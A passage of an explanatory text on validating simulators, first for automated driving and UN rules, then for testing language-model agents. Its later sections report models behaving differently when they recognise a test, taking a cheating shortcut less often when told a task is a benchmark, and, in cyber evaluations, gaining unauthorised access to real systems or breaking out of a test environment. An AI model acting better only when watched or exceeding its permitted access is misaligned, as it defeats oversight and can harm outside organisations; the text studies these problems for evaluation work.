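That rate depends on both how many errors the simulator makes and where they fall. As a made-up example, suppose a driving network would fail in 100 of 10,000 real street scenes, and a learned simulator mistakenly removes the hazard from 10% of all scenes. If the simulator's errors are unrelated to the network's failures, the simulator hides about 10 of the 100 failures.

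Now suppose both networks learned from recordings with almost no wheelchair users. The driving network fails to recognise them, and the simulator tends to replace them with walking pedestrians, whom the driving network handles well. Both networks now make errors on the same scenes. Simulated tests could miss all 100 failures even if the simulator represented 90% of scenes correctly, so its average accuracy would not reveal the problem.

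The same can happen with simulated traffic. If other drivers in the recordings nearly always braked when a car cut in, a planner may learn to cut in aggressively, and the simulated drivers may learn to brake every time. The test would then not reveal that cutting in this way is unsafe when a real driver doesn't brake.

A hand-built simulator has blind spots too, but its engineers can place a wheelchair user in the road and know exactly where that person is. Some generative simulators produce only images, with no record of where people are, so another network has to detect from the images whether the car hit anyone. If this second network, the test oracle, was trained on recordings similar to those used for the driving network, it may have the same blind spot.

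Training the simulator on separate recordings helps only if those recordings contain what the driving network's data lack. A more direct check is to add known objects to the scenes and have people confirm that the images show them correctly. For hazards that are rare in all the recordings, testers could use a hand-built virtual object in a mixed-reality test, so that the generator doesn't have to draw it, and then check the result in physical tests with dummies.

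## Showing that a simulator is accurate enough

The simulators in the previous section were accurate for some systems and courses and misleading for others, so a team can only show that a simulator is accurate enough for a particular use. Engineers call this *validation*. *Verification* is a separate check that the program solves its equations correctly, whether or not they are the right equations. For example, a team might check that halving the time step barely changes the result.

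### Fixing the claim first

*Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (Mertens and Denil, 2025) discusses a definition from the Society for Computer Simulation that ties a model's validity to its intended use, the conditions in which it applies and the accuracy that the use requires. A team that changes the use or the conditions has to validate the model again.

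Suppose the emergency-braking controller from earlier sections is claimed to stop the car before a stationary obstacle on dry city roads, by day, at up to 20 m/s. If the car stops at least 3 metres short of the obstacle in every simulated run, a 1-metre error in the simulated stopping distance would not change any verdict. If the smallest gap is 0.7 metres, the same error could mean that the real car would hit the obstacle in a run that passed in simulation. The team should set the acceptable error before it compares any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose a limit that the simulator meets.

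### Testing the parts before the whole

Engineers should check the motion model and the sensor models separately before comparing complete runs, because errors in different parts can cancel out. In the braking example, the real car responds after 0.3 seconds, slows at 6 m/s² and stops from 20 m/s in 39.3 metres. A model with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 5.36 m/s² gives the same distance, although both values are wrong. From 10 m/s, however, the real car needs 11.3 metres to stop and the model gives 10.3, so a team that compared only complete stops from 20 m/s would accept a simulator that underestimates the stopping distance at the lower speed. Recording the delay and the deceleration separately would expose both errors.

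To check the simulated sensors, engineers can place a real obstacle at measured distances, record the distance at which the real detector first reports it, and repeat the test in simulation. If the detector is a trained network, they should compare its outputs on real and simulated images, as well as the images themselves.

Engineers then run matched tests of the whole loop. In each physical run, they measure the starting speed, position and road grip, and copy these values into the simulation. They repeat both the physical and simulated runs because the results vary. The physical runs have to be new ones that weren't used to tune the simulator. If engineers adjusted the simulated tyres until the simulation matched ten physical stops, agreement on those ten stops shows only that the adjustment worked.

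The matched tests should include both difficult scenarios and randomly chosen ones. In the four-way driving experiment, an easy course made the simulation look accurate for both driving systems.

### Choosing measures and limits

Mertens and Denil describe four common measures of the difference between a simulated signal *P* and a physical one *D*, each of which can mislead in a different way.

| Measure | Formula | Weakness |
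|---|---|---|
| Root mean square error | √(mean of (*P* − *D*)²) | A short, large error can disappear in the average. |
| Normalised distance | \|*P* − *D*\| / *σ*, where *σ* is the spread of repeated simulations | It becomes huge where the spread is near zero, and a simulator with widely varying results can score well. |
| Average relative error | mean of \|*D* − *P*\| / \|*P*\| | It becomes huge where *P* is near zero. |
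| Maximum relative error | largest value of \|*D* − *P*\| / \|*P*\| | It has the same problem near zero, and one faulty reading can decide the result. |

Suppose the simulated position of a car is wrong by 0.1 metres at 99 moments and by 3 metres at one. The root mean square error is only 0.32 metres, but the single large error may have occurred just as the car passed a cyclist. Mertens and Denil leave out points where the prediction is close to zero when they calculate average relative error. In a braking test, that would exclude errors in the car's speed just before the simulated car stops, when they matter most.

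General measures of this kind help the team notice that something is wrong. To decide whether the simulator is good enough for the claim, the team should also compare the quantity in the requirement, here the stopping distance, and count false passes and false failures. A limit of, say, 1 metre should apply to the worst stop in the matched tests, not the average one.

### Recording the conditions and repeating the tests

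The matched tests cover only certain speeds, road surfaces and lighting conditions, and the team should list these with the result. If the tests covered stops between 5 and 20 m/s on dry asphalt, a simulated stop at 12 m/s on that surface is within the tested range, but one on wet cobbles is not, even if the simulator has a setting for them.

The comparisons need to be repeated for each new version of the simulator and after any change to the vehicle. Mertens and Denil point out that physical systems keep changing after delivery, through wear, maintenance and user mistakes. They propose calculating the same measures continuously with data from the system's normal operation. They demonstrated this on a gantry crane of the kind used in ports, and re-estimated the model's parameters from past data when the model no longer matched the crane. They also describe an earlier study of a small laboratory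 factory, which set one limit for a warning and another for a failure so that staff could react before the model became unusable.

Normal operation provides limited evidence because it rarely includes extreme conditions. Crane operators avoid swinging the load dangerously, and cars in service rarely brake at full force. The team still needs planned tests for these conditions.

Retraining the controller is also a reason to repeat some of the matched tests, even if the simulator has not changed. The new network may drive the car into states that the old one avoided, where the simulator's accuracy may be unknown.

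### Why realistic images aren't the criterion

Not every test needs realistic images, though people often judge a simulator by them. A planner that receives a list of obstacles doesn't use images, so a simulator can test it with plain boxes. Even a camera-based network may steer correctly with crudely drawn lane markings if it responds only to their position.

To show that a simulator is accurate enough, testers need to check that the system under test makes the same decisions with simulated and real sensor data from matched scenes. Realistic images aren't sufficient. They don't correct errors in the car's simulated motion, as the previous section noted, and they don't help a LiDAR, which measures distances. Images that look real to a person can also mislead a network, which may have learned to rely on noise and compression patterns from real cameras that people hardly notice.

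Simulation suppliers often do a different kind of check. In *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, an engineer at the simulation company rFpro explains that the company compared its simulated light, fog and cloud with theoretical data, and its camera model with both theoretical and experimental data. rFpro also records the range over which each result holds. This is useful evidence about the sensor model, but the company can't know how a customer's network will respond to the remaining errors, so the customer has to test that.

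### A limit on what simulation can guarantee

Even a careful validation leaves some difference between simulated and real outcomes, and that difference limits what any number of simulated runs can show. One way to express it is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the real world give to the same event. If *δ* is an upper bound on that distance, then for every event *A*

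|*P*real(*A*) − *P*sim(*A*)| ≤ *δ*

Failure is one such event, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + *δ*

The 10,000 clean runs from an earlier section put the bound on the simulated failure rate at 0.0003. If *δ* is 0.01, they guarantee only that the real failure rate is below 0.0103. A million clean runs would reduce the simulated bound to 0.000003, but the bound on the real rate would still be slightly above 0.01. At 150 metres a run, including *δ* weakens the 10,000-run bound from one failure per 500 kilometres to one per 15 kilometres.

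The real system may be much safer than this, because the simulator's errors may have little to do with failures or may make the simulated task harder than the real one. But a safety claim can't rely on either possibility without evidence from outside the simulator.

### Why *δ* is hard to measure

Total variation distance is very strict when it compares every detail of a run. Suppose a simulated car always stops after 39.30 metres and the real car always stops after 39.31. The event "stops after exactly 39.30 metres" has probability 1 in simulation and 0 in reality, so the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible value, even though both cars stop well before an obstacle 50 metres away. Engineers therefore have to compare something coarser, such as whether the run passed.

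For pass-or-fail results, a team can use matched tests, running each scenario both in simulation and in reality. A real failure either also occurs in simulation or is a false pass, meaning the system passed in simulation. The real failure rate is therefore at most the simulated failure rate plus the share of scenarios that give false passes. If the team draws 300 scenarios at random and finds no false passes, that share is probably below 3/300, or 0.01. This is one way to obtain the *δ* in the example.

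But if the car also passed all 300 physical runs, those runs alone would show that the real failure rate is probably below 0.01, and the 10,000 simulated runs would add nothing to the guarantee. Reducing *δ* to 0.0003 would take 10,000 matched pairs, and 10,000 failure-free physical runs would support the same claim without a simulator.

A team can avoid this problem only by making further assumptions. It might measure *δ* with one version of the controller and reuse that value for the next ten, which assumes that the simulator is equally accurate for all of them. It might also argue from physics that the braking model's error on dry asphalt can't exceed a certain amount. Both arguments can be reasonable, but the team has to state and defend them.

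The 300 scenarios must also be a random sample of the conditions in the claim. Physical tests rarely are, because a team can't schedule fog and won't put a real child in front of the car. If the team leaves out such cases, *δ* describes only the cases that were easy to stage.

### The simulation gap function

Another approach is to bound the size of the simulator's error instead of how often it changes the result. If the simulated stopping distance is never wrong by more than 1 metre, every run with a simulated margin above 1 metre is guaranteed to pass in reality too.

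Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, developed a bound of this kind, but between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, not between a simulator and the physical world. Let *f* be the next state that the simple model predicts from state *x* and command *u*, and let *f̂* be the next state in the detailed simulator. The gap function *γ* has to satisfy

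|*f̂*(*x*, *u*) − *f*(*x*, *u*)| ≤ *γ*(*x*, *u*)

for every permitted state and command, with a separate function for each part of the state. A constant would also work, but a function can be small where the two models agree and large where they don't.

Sangeerth and Jagtap represent *γ* with a small neural network. They sample states and commands, run one step in both models for each combination, and train the network so that its output is at least as large as every gap they observed, while keeping its largest output low. That covers only the sampled points. To cover those in between, they add the constant

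*L*₁√(*ε*ₓ² + *ε*ᵤ²) + *L*₂ₓ*ε*ₓ + *L*₂ᵤ*ε*ᵤ

Here *ε*ₓ and *ε*ᵤ are the greatest distances from any state or command to the nearest sampled one. *L*₁ limits how fast the network's output can change, and *L*₂ₓ and *L*₂ᵤ limit how fast the true gap can change. Between a sampled point and its neighbours, the network's output can fall slightly and the true gap can rise slightly, and the constant is large enough to cover both.

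The researchers tried the method on a wheeled robot that can move in any direction. They first designed a controller with the simple model, but when they ran it in Gazebo, the detailed simulator, the robot hit an obstacle. With a second controller, which allowed for any error up to *γ* at each step, the robot reached its target without a collision. A similar change kept a simulated pendulum within its permitted angles.

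The bound for the robot is loose. With the constants in the paper, the added term is about 0.20 and the network's output reaches 0.11, so the bound is about 0.31 in the simulator's units of distance. The robot moves at most 0.3 units along each axis in one step, so the guarantee would hold even for a robot that hardly moved when it should have moved at full speed. Closer sampling would tighten the bound but take longer, and this simple example already took about a day and a half.

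The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The gap changes smoothly. If a wheel suddenly slips or the robot touches a wall, the gap may jump.
- The estimates of *L*₂ₓ and *L*₂ᵤ are high enough. The researchers calculated them from a finite number of samples, so the formal proof rests partly on an estimate.
- The same state and command always lead to the same next state, which is not true of a flaky simulator.
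- The samples cover the whole range. For two position coordinates and two speed commands, the stated spacing requires hundreds of millions of combinations. A camera image has far too many possible values for this.
- The detailed simulator resembles reality. Sangeerth and Jagtap leave the extension to the physical world for future work.

The method still requires physical data. Applying it to a real car would mean putting the car into each sampled state, including states just before a crash, and recording what happens next. The main practical lesson is to design the controller with a margin for the simulator's error instead of checking for that error only at the end.

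### What the new UN rules require

Regulators now have to decide how much of this evidence to ask for. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other, a global technical regulation, falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

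Regulation 185 is not yet in force and will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. In a notification dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than one-fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

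The global technical regulation has no direct effect on manufacturers. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each member country starts its own process for adopting all or part of the text, or gives written notice of why it can't. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations.

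Both versions ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The evidence has to come from simulation, track tests and real roads, and virtual test tools have to meet what UN News calls "strict credibility criteria". London gives a more detailed account of the draft. Manufacturers have to

- describe each simulation toolchain, with its scope, limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty;
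- document estimates of numerical error;
- review the results of validation tests and explain any differences between simulated and real results.

According to London, the draft sets no minimum fidelity or accuracy threshold but calls for the quality of the simulation to match the risk. A late amendment to the global version, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), added an explicit duty to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain.

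These criteria correspond closely to the validation steps above, except that nobody has said how small the error must be. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most companies selling cars in the United States, supported the global regulation but called its simulation requirements "extremely prescriptive", because they extend to the qualifications of individual staff. It also objected that the text gives no benchmark for "sufficient" validation. A numerical benchmark would make the requirements more prescriptive, but without one a manufacturer could meet every documentary requirement and still not know whether an authority will accept an error of 1 metre.

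Draft guidance on simulation credibility might settle some of these questions, but it is unfinished and adds no new obligations. In September 2026, the UN working party sent it on for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

The European Union already has approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which the Commission amended in March 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*. Technical guidance from the JRC, the Commission's research centre, has an appendix on assessing the credibility of a virtual toolchain, and the existing United Nations regulation on driver-assistance systems has an annex on the same subject.

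### What the technical standards add

*ISO 26262*, described earlier, covers malfunctioning electronics, while *ISO 21448* covers hazards that arise even when every part works as designed. The racing car's LiDAR, for example, misread shiny walls although it was not broken. According to Siemens, which sells simulation software, the aim is to find unknown unsafe scenarios and turn them into known safe ones, and simulation is one way to do this.

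Simulation is good for finding unknown combinations of known conditions, such as a slow processor in fog. It can't reveal a hazard that its builders left out, so a team following the standard also needs real driving to find such hazards.

*ISO/PAS 8800* covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance on machine learning in aviation. Both cover how developers collect and manage data as well as how they test the finished network. If a simulator produces training images, an assessor therefore needs to know whether those images represent the intended conditions and whether the simulator is accurate enough to test the trained network. Evidence on one question doesn't answer the other, especially if the same simulator is used for both training and testing.

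### Approving systems largely on virtual tests

The best argument for virtual approval is that no other method covers enough situations. A manufacturer can't stage thousands of near-collisions with real pedestrians or repeat a full programme of track tests every time it retrains a network. It can run equivalent tests in a simulator, and an authority can ask for variations that the manufacturer didn't choose. Supporters of physical testing tend to overlook that passing 20 track tests reveals very little about a car's failure rate, however realistic the track is.

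The argument against relying on a simulator's validation is that the manufacturer usually supplies the system, the simulator and the comparison between them. Independent tests in the same simulator would not correct its errors. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance that would let authorities run confirmatory tests virtually, within the scope and capability of the toolchain. That limit is sensible because a result outside the simulator's scope means little, but it also means that such tests can't expose a hazard the simulator doesn't include.

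Officials working on other vehicle regulations have been cautious about virtual testing. A workshop in May 2026 concluded that it should remain an alternative to physical testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026). Participants had not yet agreed on how to treat uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility, which determine whether a pass in simulation is accepted.

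How far an authority relies on simulation should depend on the claim. Virtual tests can reasonably supply most of the evidence for stopping distances on dry roads, because the physics is well understood, physical tests are cheap, and a team can require a simulated margin larger than the error it has measured. Relying on simulation is harder to justify for a claim that the car will fail less than once in 100,000 kilometres, in all the traffic and weather it will meet, because that claim depends on rare situations in which hardly anyone has compared the simulator with reality.

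The UN rules partly address this by requiring manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform after release. The resulting data can reveal false passes that no test programme would have found, and engineers can use them to correct the simulator. But the data come from public roads, where mistakes can hurt people, so an authority that relies on monitoring also needs to limit the harm from early mistakes, for instance by restricting the first vehicles to low speeds and a small area.

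## Simulated environments for language-model agents

A language-model agent combines a language model, which is a neural network that generates text, with code that carries out the actions specified in the text. The agent might search files, change a database or send a message. Developers test agents in simulated environments for much the same reasons that carmakers use simulation. They can run thousands of tests without the risk that a mistake will, for example, cancel a real customer's flight.

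The terms from the earlier sections apply to language-model agents by analogy, but people who evaluate these agents usually speak of "environments" and "benchmarks" instead.

| Control system | Language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Controller | The language model and its surrounding code |
| Command | A request to a software tool, or a message to the user |
| Measurement | The tool's output, or the user's reply |
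| Reference | What the user wants, which the agent may have to find out by asking |
| Plant | Files, online services, users and other agents |
| Plant model | A sandbox, meaning a closed-off computer system, with simulated users and tools |

Most agent tests resemble software-in-the-loop tests because they run the model and code that the developer plans to release. A test with a simulated user is closed-loop because the agent's messages affect the user's replies.

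Some parts of a sandbox can match the real system exactly, which a simulated tyre never does. For example, a copied database returns the same results as the original. Inaccuracies come mainly from the simulated users and from outside services that are too complicated to copy. No equations describe how a customer behaves, so evaluators usually have a second language model play the customer. This simulated user is a learned simulator, so it can have the same blind spots as the learned driving simulators described earlier.

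### A customer-service test, step by step

τ-bench is a widely used test of customer-service agents, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A task runs as follows:

1. The test program sets up a database of customers and orders or flights, and gives the agent the company's rules and a set of tools for reading and changing the database.
2. It gives the simulated user an instruction that the agent can't see, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle.
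3. The user writes a message. The agent replies or uses a tool, and the conversation continues until the user's requests are settled or the user gives up.
4. The program compares the final database with the one expected result and searches the agent's messages for any facts the user needed. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

The simulated user can change the difficulty of the task without anyone noticing. *UserProxyBench* (2026) warns that if the user gives away information, invents facts or stops too early, the agent is no longer solving the intended problem. For example, an agent that forgets to ask for an order number can still pass if the user volunteers it. *UserProxyBench* therefore scores the user separately on how well it keeps to its role, although a simulated user can do this perfectly and still behave unlike a person.

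### How simulated users differ from people

Replacing only the simulated user can noticeably change an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o on the 115 shop tasks. It succeeded in 67.0% of them when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when the newer Sonnet 4.5 did. The newer model may be better at the role, or its training data may have included the tasks.

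The researchers then had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, defined by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. They measured the disagreement as

error = the sum over levels of *wᵢ* × |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

where *hᵢ* is the success rate with people at level *i*, *sᵢ* is the rate with the simulated user, and *wᵢ* is the share of human conversations at that level. For participants in the United States, the error was 15.1 percentage points.

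The overall averages are much closer, at 45.2% with people and 50% with simulated users, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. Chance explains some of the first difference, because an agent that can sometimes do a task may still fail it five times in a row. Chance is less likely to explain the second, because rerunning those tasks with simulated users would tend to move the rate towards the average for all shop tasks, about 68%, not down to 39%. However, each success level contained only three tasks.

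The simulated user also represented some people better than others, which a single score from a simulated user does not show. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates for the same two groups were 52.1% and 33.4%.

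Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, whose title uses a roboticists' term for the reality gap. They had 451 people and 31 simulated users work through all 165 τ-bench tasks with the same agent, based on GPT-5.2. The table compares the people with one of the simulated users, GPT-4o.

| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
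|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| try a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users create an "easy mode" for agents. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulated users, reaching up to 77.8%. People were also more likely than simulated users to complain when something went wrong.

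To compare the simulated users, the researchers turned each kind of behaviour into a score:

score = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

Here *M* is the simulated user's rate and *H* is the human rate, so identical rates score 100. For politeness, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / 64.3, or about 48. The researchers averaged such scores with measures of how closely the agent's success rate and the users' survey answers matched the results with real people. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the resulting index, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation scored between 46.9 and 67.2. Asking GPT-5-mini to act more like the people in the study made some of its habits more realistic but lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6.

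These human results have limits too. The participants were paid to play customers and had no real money or holiday at stake, so the gap between simulated users and actual customers could be larger. They also often disagreed with τ-bench's test oracle. They rated 70.6% of the conversations it failed as successful, and a third of those it passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The oracle may still have been right in some of these cases, because a customer may be pleased with a refund that breaks the company's rules, or may not know that the agent recorded the wrong item.

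Developers have also begun to train agents with simulated users, according to *UserProxyBench*. An agent might then exploit the simulated user, as a policy can exploit its plant model. It might learn to depend on customers who state everything at once and never lose patience. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then testing them with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents still rank in the same order.

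### When the system recognises the test

A realistic environment is of little use if the system behaves differently because it is being tested, as engineers learned from Volkswagen. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software in its diesel cars that detected the official emissions test, in which a car drives on rollers in a laboratory, following a set pattern of speeds. The software checked the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. If these matched the test, it turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

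The laboratory measurements were accurate, so better instruments would not have helped. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

A language model can distinguish tests from real use without anyone programming it to, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers wrote to detect emissions tests. The model can do this because its training data include a great deal of text about how people test such models. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*, a term that does not imply consciousness.

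In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 746 transcripts of both. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that indicated a test. They calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

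The models may have responded partly to writing style. Among real-use transcripts, the identity of the model that wrote the transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores, although it doesn't indicate whether the conversation was a test. The real-use transcripts also came from public collections, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

Asking a model directly gives an upper limit on how often it would recognise a test unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. A more common method is to look for remarks about being tested in the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in one set of tests. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

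These rates are lower limits. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, reports that the model mentioned testing about as often in most of its safety tests as in real use. It adds that a model that doesn't mention testing may still have recognised a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) in tests but not in real use. They looked for cases in which the model added type hints although its reasoning never mentioned a test.

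Researchers can also look in a model's internal calculations for signs that it recognizes it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier using these calculations could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. But *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that such classifiers respond mostly to the layout of benchmark questions and fail on free-form prompts, so they may not be detecting recognition of a test.

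### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that can recognise a test may not behave differently as a result, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a joint post from Apollo Research and OpenAI, conclude that recognition has already influenced the results of behavioural tests. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that some models try harder to pass, while others comply more readily with harmful requests when nothing real seems to be at stake.

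An informal experiment found the Volkswagen pattern of better behavior under test in a language model. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, falling from 57% to 53%. Because only the added sentence differed, the result is good evidence that the sentence affected Fable 5.2's behavior on this task. However, peralice tested only one task over a couple of days and calls the results very tentative. A model that is told it is being tested may also behave differently from one that infers it.

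According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI tested whether six of its models respected warnings, then looked at comparable cases in anonymised records from Codex, its programming tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

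The models' inferences about the test's purpose may explain this. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its inputs, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it mistook the warning for such an instruction. This is a correlation, and the test cases only roughly matched the real ones. The scores were still useful for comparing models, since those that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*.

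Anthropic checks whether a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its decisions. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the test transcripts, a reviewer with access to the model's internal calculations linked recognition of the test to a choice the model made. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that the report gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how to correct the test results.

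Testers can estimate how much a model's recognition of a test affects its behavior by suppressing that recognition and running the test again. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal calculations to make it less likely to mention being tested. In some cases, the model then behaved worse. The alteration may affect more than recognition, so the estimate is only rough.

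Developers can compare tests with real use, as OpenAI did, which is the equivalent of driving the diesel cars on ordinary roads. They can also build tests from real conversations, but like recorded drives, these lack responses to any new action the system takes, so simulated tools have to supply them. Infobae reports that inconsistencies in the simulated responses can reveal to a model that it is being tested. OpenAI adds that newer models are better at detecting these inconsistencies, so a newer model may recognize a simulated environment that an older one did not.

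### When the test is not sealed off

Steering commands in a SIL test can't move a real car, but the same agent command can work on a simulated service or a real one. Only the network configuration determines which one it reaches.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests, run with an outside partner, of how well models could break into computers in a fictional network. The models were told that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in all.

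Most of the time, the models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. This reverses the usual worry about evaluation awareness, because the harm came from mistaking the real world for a test. A model that behaves well only when it believes the consequences are real is therefore risky even during testing. When there were signs that the targets were real, the newest of the three models stopped and the oldest continued. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models respond better.

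Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. That seems a fair account of how the models got out, but the company also says that one model went further than it should have, regardless of what it believed about its surroundings. Correct settings may not be enough to contain models either, since OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that its models had broken out of a test environment that really was isolated.

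Teams can check every route to the internet before a test begins, monitor the runs live and tell the agent exactly which systems it may touch. Anthropic says the first two measures could have revealed the problem sooner. It also argues that test environments need the same security as any other system that runs a powerful model, since even a sandbox with nothing sensitive in it can be a starting point for harm elsewhere.

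Cutting the test environment off from the internet makes the test less realistic, because many agents use the internet in their normal work. A team can put copies of websites inside the environment, but must then keep the copies consistent enough that the agent doesn't detect the test.
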